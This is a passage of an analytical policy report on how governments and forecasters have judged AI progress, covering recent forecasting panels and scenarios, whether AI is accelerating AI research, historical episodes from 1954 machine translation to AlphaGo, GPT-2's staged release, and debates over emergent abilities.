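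Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore don't seem to come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

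Individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the program. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well.

In this tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk by 2100. Officials therefore could not have used short-term accuracy to decide whom to trust about the long term, as they would like to do.

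The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked the panel how well the best model would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the section was so small. According to a reader's comment on the post, it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. Each problem was worth nearly seven points, so the experts' 2026 forecast amounted to two correct answers.

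In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

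Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's long-run average. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert forecast 2030. The typical expert seems to have expected the old trend to continue for the rest of the year and then slow. Superforecasters, the more pessimistic group in 2022, forecast 2028.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. They found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

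Those leaders have a better recent record than their critics expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, which predicted slower progress than occurred. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Company leaders can see unreleased models, which gives them a large advantage in forecasting six months ahead but a much smaller one in forecasting ten years ahead. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare. The tournament gives little reason to think that a good record on short-term questions carries over to forecasts about superintelligence.

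The wording of a question can also make a panel's forecasts misleading. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario was close to human-level AI, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option. The institute's report also presented the answers as probabilities, which the institute corrected after criticism. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid", but someone could be sure of that figure and still see no chance that most panellists would choose it.

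Officials may soon get many more forecasts, and more cheaply. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. But a minister deciding on a policy needs to know how adopting it would change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought AI forecasters were still behind the best humans.

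### Government scenarios

For the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 and concluded that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. They gave no probabilities for these four scenarios. If progress stalled, AI would still need close human support for work that takes people hours. If it accelerated, AI would match or surpass people at cognitive tasks generally.

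To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues attached a rule to each for how the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow. They took METR's seven-month doubling time for software tasks as the starting rate. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the rules give roughly these multiples of its time horizon:

| Scenario | Rule | By September 2026 | By June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
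| Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 3.2 | 27 |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 3.6 | 310 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 3.9 | 110,000 |

The last figure has no practical meaning, and Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at tasks that take one month. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show how much the forecast date depends on it. Using 30% instead gives a date of 2027 for the accelerated scenario, and using 3% gives 2034. Without acceleration, the date would be 2037.

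The scenarios differ widely by 2030 but only slightly in the first year, and progress on software tasks has already exceeded all four. The work-week horizon in METR's November update is about 11 times GPT-5's 214 minutes. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but even half that growth would exceed every scenario. The scenarios start too low because the seven-month average doubling time includes the slower early years. An official who used them to test a cybersecurity plan would have done better to add a faster one. They may be more accurate for robotics and social skills, which the paper also covers and where the experts expected slower progress.

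Britain has its own scenarios. For the first version, in 2023, officials took five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that contradicted themselves, and experts voted for the five most useful of the remaining 13. The government did not publish the result until April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates these with five scenarios on three paths for capability. Departments are meant to test a policy against each scenario. A three-year retraining scheme, for instance, might work well in "Augmented Growth", where people stay involved in most tasks, but come too late in "Transformation Economy", where they don't.

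The British paper concludes that capabilities will keep increasing even if the pace slows, whereas the OECD paper includes a plateau among its possibilities. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a range much like the OECD's, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. These documents are not independent of one another. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* says that the OECD's scenarios contributed to the safety report, and Bengio was one of the nine experts interviewed for those scenarios. Another interviewee was a researcher at UK AISI, which helped write the British paper.

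Nobody can score a scenario that has no probability, so scenario writers can't build a track record as forecasters do. Hearing that two dangers are both plausible also gives little help to a minister who can afford to guard against only one. Sarma and colleagues reply that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This works for cheap preparations, such as drafting a contingency plan, but expensive ones require someone to estimate, at least roughly, how likely the danger is.

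### Why dates for general AI moved later while test scores beat forecasts

Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. Some of the dates then moved later again, while models were scoring higher on benchmarks than forecast. Questions about general AI and questions about benchmarks measure different things, so these results do not necessarily show that forecasters were wrong in both directions.

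A forecasting question about a benchmark depends on one score, but a question about general AI may require a system to meet several conditions, so its date depends on the last one met. Suppose a system must pass a set of written exams, which forecasters expect in 2028, and assemble a model car with robot hands, which they expect in 2032. If models pass the exams two years early, the date stays at 2032. If the assembly task then takes a year longer than expected, the date moves to 2033, even though the exam forecast was too pessimistic.

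AI abilities improve at very different rates. Hobbs and colleagues cite METR estimates that the length of tasks AI could manage doubled every 2.5 months for science questions and every 20 months for self-driving cars.

Forecast dates can also move later simply because time passes. If a forecaster gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the median date is always about six and a half years away. If it hasn't arrived after a year, the median date moves a year later, even though the forecaster is no more pessimistic.

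The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a particularly demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if they did. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel said. Reports of AGI forecasts should always include the definition along with the date.

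### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these methods rely to some extent on the past, which would be a poor guide if AI began to do much of the work of improving AI. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much of this work AI is doing.

AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its dates on this possibility. Its original model estimates when developers will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) this would take. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its dates slightly earlier and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. Uncertainty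 in the time horizons carries over to any forecast based on them, and it is greatest for the newest models.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

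These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. With s at 26%, even an infinitely fast Claude would make research only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. If Claude also helped them do their part 1.5 times as fast, research would go just over twice as fast. The share that Claude leads is therefore a poor guide to acceleration unless one also knows how much Claude helps with the rest. The formula treats the 26% as a share of working time, which may not be how Anthropic counted it.

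METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as in the comparison period, with a range from 1.5 to more than 2. Claude-led work alone could explain a speedup of 1.35 times, which is below even the low end of that range. Claude's help with other work could account for the difference, but so could more computing power, new ideas from Anthropic's researchers, or unusually slow progress in the comparison period, which METR warned about.

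Naam objects that AI is much less useful in real research than its test scores suggest. If agents are reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, as he estimates for OpenAI, researchers will have to check the agents' work too often to save much time. He is an outsider relying on figures the companies chose to publish, so he can show that a large speed-up is unproven but cannot rule one out.

Older evidence was mixed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI coding assistants did not make expert software engineers more productive in their own area, along with other studies that found gains. The assistants in the 2025 trial are now well out of date. Hobbs and colleagues also object that researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, a delay that better models won't necessarily remove.

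For a speed-up in research to lead to runaway progress, each doubling of AI capability must also take less time than the last. Suppose each doubling makes research *a* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *b* times as much research because the easiest ideas are gone. Each doubling then takes *b/a* times as long as the last. If *a* is 1.3 and *b* is 1.17, the ratio is 0.9 and progress follows the OECD's accelerating rule. If *b* is 1.69, the ratio is 1.3 and progress follows the slowing rule. AI speeds up research by the same amount in both cases, so the difference comes from how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which neither Anthropic's 26% nor METR's 1.9 measures.

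A developer could measure *a* directly. It could assign research teams at random to its newest model or to last year's, give them equal computing budgets and compare how long they take to reach the same result. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the speed-up was growing. To estimate *b*, the developer would also need records of how much research each past improvement had taken. But a company in a close race may not want to slow down half its teams, and it has little reason to publish the results.

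Sarma and colleagues recommend that developers agree on standard measures, with government help if competition prevents it. They suggest that governments revisit any plan based on slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. By the formula above, 50% is the lowest share at which AI-led work could double the pace of research even if the rest of the work went no faster.

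## Government judgements of AI before large language models

Officials had to judge AI long before METR or Epoch AI published trend lines. Between 1954 and 2017, governments reacted to a translation demonstration, a mathematician's survey, a foreign research plan and a series of Go matches. Each time, they judged what machines could do, or soon would, and made a separate decision about funding, so they could get one right and the other wrong.

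### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how it worked. The program had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, with at most two English equivalents for each, and six rules, based only on neighbouring items, for choosing between equivalents and changing word order. For instance, the stem "ugl-" could mean "coal" or "angle". The program printed "angle" if the ending that followed was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya".

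The team chose just over 60 sentences that suited these rules. None was a question, a negative or a compound sentence. Most were statements about chemistry that followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal", and the program could have handled more like them with a larger dictionary. About 20 covered other topics, and the team wrote dictionary entries and codes specially for them. Reporters preferred to quote these, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", although they were weaker evidence than the chemistry sentences that the method would extend to new text.

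Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate in important fields within five years, or perhaps three. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), published in the New York Times, reported the small vocabulary but described "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Storing words was easier than choosing the right translation. A sentence of ten items with two possible equivalents each has 1,024 possible translations, even before any change in word order. With five equivalents each, it has nearly 10 million, and the program needs rules to find the right one.

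Sponsors had their own reasons to be hopeful, since American officials knew little about Soviet science and wanted to read more of it. Even so, Georgetown got no official money until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation gave it a grant with funds from the CIA. According to Hutchins, the grant seemed at the time to be a response to Soviet interest in machine translation. But Soviet researchers had seen the reports from New York, and the prototype they had ready by early 1956 followed the Georgetown design in many respects. American sponsors were therefore responding partly to Soviet interest that American publicity had encouraged. Within months of the grant, the Georgetown group abandoned its 1954 approach.

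By 1964 the US government had been paying for such research for about a decade, at a total cost of some $20 million, and its sponsors asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) examined quality, cost and demand separately. For quality, it used a study that had people read Russian papers in machine translation and in ordinary human translation. Compared with readers of the human versions, readers of the machine versions did worse on every measure:

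| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation with human editing cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its own human translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. A government translation service cost only $16, but per 1,000 English words. English usually needs more words than Russian, which has no articles, so the true gap was smaller. Even so, the government service was cheaper unless the English was more than twice as long as the Russian. The Air Force's machine service was also slow, taking 109 days on average to deliver a document.

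ALPAC found no shortage of translators for machine translation to relieve. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The $16 translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The government as a whole spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, less than the total cost of a decade of research meant to make translation cheaper.

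ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Both conclusions were right, and neither depended on ALPAC's weakest argument, which compared fluent sentences from the 1954 system with clumsy output from four later systems. Hutchins objects that the 1954 system was a showcase built for a small sample of sentences. More fluent output on easier text does not show that a system is better, much as a higher score obtained with a better harness does not show that a model is better.

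The funding decision was harsher than ALPAC's advice. ALPAC wanted the government to continue supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and its chairman suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centres. According to a covering letter, this suggestion came from a fear that the report, read alone, might end that support too. The fear was reasonable because most funded research on language processing at the time was for full-scale machine translation (Hutchins, 1996), so the field had little other funding.

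It is hard to say how much of the later fall in funding ALPAC caused. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report came out, found only a small number of American institutions with machine-translation projects and thought the enthusiasm had already gone. Pangeanic, a translation company, calls the report's impact partly exaggerated, since some American projects continued. The Air Force kept using its translation machine until 1970, then replaced it with a newer system.

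ALPAC's finding on demand was sound for 1966 but a poor guide to the technology's long-term value. The committee counted the translations people would request at the prices of the time, mostly for scientists who could already read most of their field's papers in English. One subsidised programme received five times as many requests as it could fill, which suggested that this count might understate demand, but ALPAC dismissed the requests on the grounds that demand for almost anything free is "insatiable". Free online translation later met that demand, for web pages and messages that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

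### The Lighthill report, 1973

According to the Royal Society (2025), Britain's Science Research Council was worried that British AI research was not delivering what it had promised, and a leading department at Edinburgh was divided over administration and access to computers. The council sought an independent view from one man, Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey together with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

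Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or translating text. Category C used computer models to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was "building robots", by which he meant programs and machines that imitate human abilities in a restricted setting, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks, without doing a useful job. He thought A and C had achieved something, though less than people had hoped. B was meant to connect them, but he judged that it was failing. Without it, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

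Lighthill's main technical argument was the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each player's turn separately, means considering about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means about 2.3 trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two moves further in the same time. He concluded that programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, such as a formula for scoring chess positions, which implied that the intelligence came from the programmer.

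Lighthill applied the same reasoning to the most impressive demonstration of the day. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program that could discuss a simulated table of blocks in ordinary English and follow instructions to stack them. Lighthill praised the work highly but pointed out that it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation about this tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much larger one. The same caution would have helped the sponsors of 1954. Lighthill's prediction proved right, as programs built on hand-written rules kept failing outside small domains.

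John McCarthy, a founder of the field who worked at Stanford, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* points out that a *heuristic* normally means a device for reducing this explosion. One such method, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. It works best when the program examines good moves first, and in the best case it reduces those 2.3 trillion sequences to about 3 million. It also works for many games besides chess. The explosion was therefore a strong argument against exhaustive search but a weaker one against general methods.

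McCarthy's larger objection was that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main purpose, to study how information and problem-solving are structured, whether in a person or a machine. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh research group, made a similar point by comparing robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to develop aerodynamics, which applies to both aircraft and birds, and Michie argued that robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking their opinions.

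Both men had a stake in the outcome, but their objection to the categories seems right. If basic research counts only when it helps an application or brain science, it will look unsuccessful until it does. They were less convincing about how well the research was going. McCarthy admitted that AI had been "only moderately successful", that some researchers had published predictions that failed, and that many papers reported a computer doing something new without explaining how. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who defended category B, thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories, but Michie rejected this.

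Lighthill gave no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report omitted his specific comments on British projects. According to the reprint's overview, the report nevertheless caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the funding council, which lasted almost a decade. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so it was not simply following outside advice. Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. That belief made him likely from the start to judge category B harshly.

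Lighthill's forecast for general-purpose systems held up for the 25 years it covered. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, relied on enormous computing power and a great deal of chess knowledge from its designers, and it could only play chess. Lighthill's doubts about learning were less accurate. He wrote that machine reading of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks, which learn from examples, to read handwritten cheques. He had seen that programs need large amounts of knowledge and assumed that people would have to enter it. This was a fair reading of the programs he examined, but it gave the council little reason to withdraw from the basic research that might have found another way for programs to acquire knowledge.

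### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981 to 1992

Britain resumed funding AI because of a Japanese plan, although nobody had refuted Lighthill. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners wanted machines to perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. Their goals included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, with people doing the remaining 10%.

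Foreign governments were judging Japan's Fifth Generation project by its announcement, because none of the planned machines existed. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European delegations mainly concluded from the project's conference that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. Neither conclusion concerned whether logic programs could understand language. Japan's recent success in cars and memory chips made both conclusions plausible, but Japanese firms in those industries had been improving products that already worked.

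*Project START* lists the American corporate research consortium MCC, the European Community's ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey Programme as the responses to what people called "Japan's challenge". Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes how the US government followed with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it over a decade from 1983. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Japan was only part of the reason for the initiative. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes DARPA managers who already wanted a large computing programme and used the Japanese threat to sell it to Congress.

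According to a short history by AIWS, Japan invited Britain to join its project, but the government declined after a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom had considered the offer. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with about £350 million from government and industry, and its work on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" brought AI back into favour. In 1972, Lighthill had approved of a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly because it had a specific practical aim. A decade later, Britain changed course in response to a Japanese project of the general kind he had warned against.

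By 1992, Japanese researchers had built parallel machines with hundreds of processors and had roughly reached the lower end of the speed target. They had also trained a generation of computer scientists. They did not come close to building machines that could converse or translate as planned, and the ministry gave the software away because companies showed little interest in it. The hardware mattered much less than the project's planners had expected, because ordinary workstations with conventional chips had improved so quickly that few customers needed a special computer for logic.

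Western governments were therefore wrong about the threat, but the money they spent in response had real benefits. Strategic Computing did not deliver the machine intelligence it had promised, but it helped pay for parallel computing and for early self-driving vans at Carnegie Mellon University. In Europe, the report on the project's success credits it with making collaborative research between companies and universities the standard model for government funding. Governments could have had these benefits without believing that Japan was about to take over the computer industry. Justifying a programme by a rival's progress also leaves it vulnerable if the rival disappoints, even if the research is going well.

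### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, made the description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" famous with his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 had shocked the United States into creating NASA and spending far more on science education. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Less than two months later, the Chinese government issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

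A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly 4 billion sequences. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, which let it ignore almost all of those sequences. It learned both skills from human games and from playing against itself. Lighthill had noted in 1972 that nobody considered learning programs suitable for chess, and had concluded that people had to supply a program's judgement. AlphaGo showed that this was no longer necessary for Go, but not that the method would work for jobs without fixed rules, a clear winner and millions of practice games.

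The claim about policy is easier to check, because the dates are public:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's State Council, its cabinet, lists AI among 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" guidelines |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese government bodies issue a three-year AI plan |
| March 2017 | Science minister Wan Gang says that his ministry is drafting a national AI plan |
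| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* |

The Ke Jie match cannot have prompted the plan, because Wan had announced more than two months earlier that it was being drafted. The State Council's plan came 16 months after the match against Lee Sedol, so that match could have influenced it. But AI was already a national priority in 2015, and the three-year plan came so soon after the Lee match that much of the work on it had probably begun before. The 2017 plan cites competition between countries, noting that the major developed ones were treating AI as a national strategy. The White House had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016.

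AlphaGo most likely raised the priority of a policy that already existed, and it gave officials an example that everyone understood. Showing a larger effect would require policy drafts from before and after March 2016, which the Chinese government has not published. The decision to invest was still reasonable, because by 2017 neural networks had also made large gains in recognising speech and images, which were much better evidence of economic value than success at a board game.

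The "Sputnik moment" account overstates the role of one dramatic event. It has been popular anyway, perhaps because it gives a government both an interpretation of a result and a course of action. In January 2025, American commentators used the phrase again for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this time with the United States as the country that had to catch up.

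## From GPT-2 to GPT-4: surprise at language models and the use of training compute in law

Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, became a policy question in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. Four years later, ChatGPT and GPT-4 led governments to hold a summit, set up testing institutes and write rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The rules treated computation as a usable guide to what a model could do, although researchers still disagreed about whether anyone could predict a model's abilities from its size.

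### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it scored a record 70.7% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, while people score above 92%. About half its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. Other samples repeated themselves or described fires burning under water.

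OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a version with 8% of the parameters. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also asked governments to measure the progress of such systems more systematically. In May it adopted a "staged release", in which it published larger versions one at a time and studied the effects of each. It published the full model that November.

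Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. The Next Web collected such reactions, including a complaint that journalists had seen the results early while researchers had not. It also pointed out that the headlines went further than OpenAI had. The company had withheld GPT-2 because it wasn't sure the model was safe, but much of the public probably came to believe it was known to be dangerous. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one headline "overwrought", although she found GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike.

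Some evidence supported the worry about fake news. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the New York Times, though a person had helped select the samples. Detection was also difficult, even though OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in 100 was machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

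When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence about the original decision, because few people had been able to use the full model until then. It is better evidence that the feared harms did not appear in the months after the release. Withholding GPT-2 probably did little to delay access to such a model, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. OpenAI seems to have been right about what such programs would eventually be able to do, but premature in worrying about GPT-2.

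People later remembered the episode as a false alarm, and the warning as more confident than it had been. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, written when Anthropic withheld a model in 2026, opens by saying that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, notes that some of the people behind the 2019 announcement had since moved to Anthropic, and describes their method as "scare, hype, release". The overlap is a reason to be wary of how the company describes its own models, but GPT-2's record is weak evidence about what a different model can do. The 2019 warning relied on text samples and guesses about misuse, whereas Anthropic, as The Decoder notes, gave concrete findings, which outsiders could at least begin to check.

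### How ChatGPT and GPT-4 moved governments

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had a million users within five days. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Ministers could try these systems themselves, which made a stronger impression on them than benchmark scores did. Later in March, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter warned of "unpredictable" models with "emergent capabilities".

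*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how AI companies' own predictions reached heads of government. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting AI executives, and President Joe Biden recounted an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. O'Shaughnessy thought that leaders were extrapolating a recent trend without noticing how many assumptions this required, and that the focus on future systems let companies avoid questions about their current ones. For instance, the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated in the summer of 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

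He also suggested that progress would need new technical breakthroughs as well as more data and computing. He was partly right, since reasoning models were one such breakthrough, but they arrived within about a year.

The main government decisions came soon afterwards:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the largest models to report to the government |
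| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain turned a taskforce from earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, and the United States announced its own institute, which became CAISI. The EU's original 2021 proposal for its AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT had no single use, so legislators added rules for the models themselves.

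Governments could see the value of a testing institute without accepting predictions of superintelligence. Such an institute costs little compared with a licensing scheme, and the evidence it produces helps with the evidence dilemma. But its tests can't prove that a model is harmless. A model that misbehaves in 3% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* makes this point about tests in general, and quotes the British institute as saying that it would not designate any system as "safe".

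Some analysts thought governments were too impressed by AI. In April 2023 Chatham House advised policymakers to give AI's failures more weight than its successes, especially where the failures followed consistent patterns that might indicate "inherent limitations". This was good advice for a government about to use AI to decide who gets welfare payments, but it was less useful for forecasting, because some consistent failures disappeared when developers built a larger model.

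### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

One such failure was on a test called Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did no better than guessing at any size when given one example. Its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM had a broadly similar design, and its largest version succeeded with about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

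In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones did not. They called these abilities *emergent* because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, nobody could predict them in next year's model by testing this year's.

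Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these leaps came from the scoring rule. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability

P(exact match) = p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

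| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A reader who sees only the last column would think the first model couldn't do the task at all and the fourth had suddenly learned it. A small test makes this worse, because on 100 questions the first model would score zero about nine times out of ten, even though it gets half the tokens right.

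Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% gets no credit. If the right answer gains two percentage points, the model gets full credit. When many questions are this close, a slight improvement can raise the score a lot.

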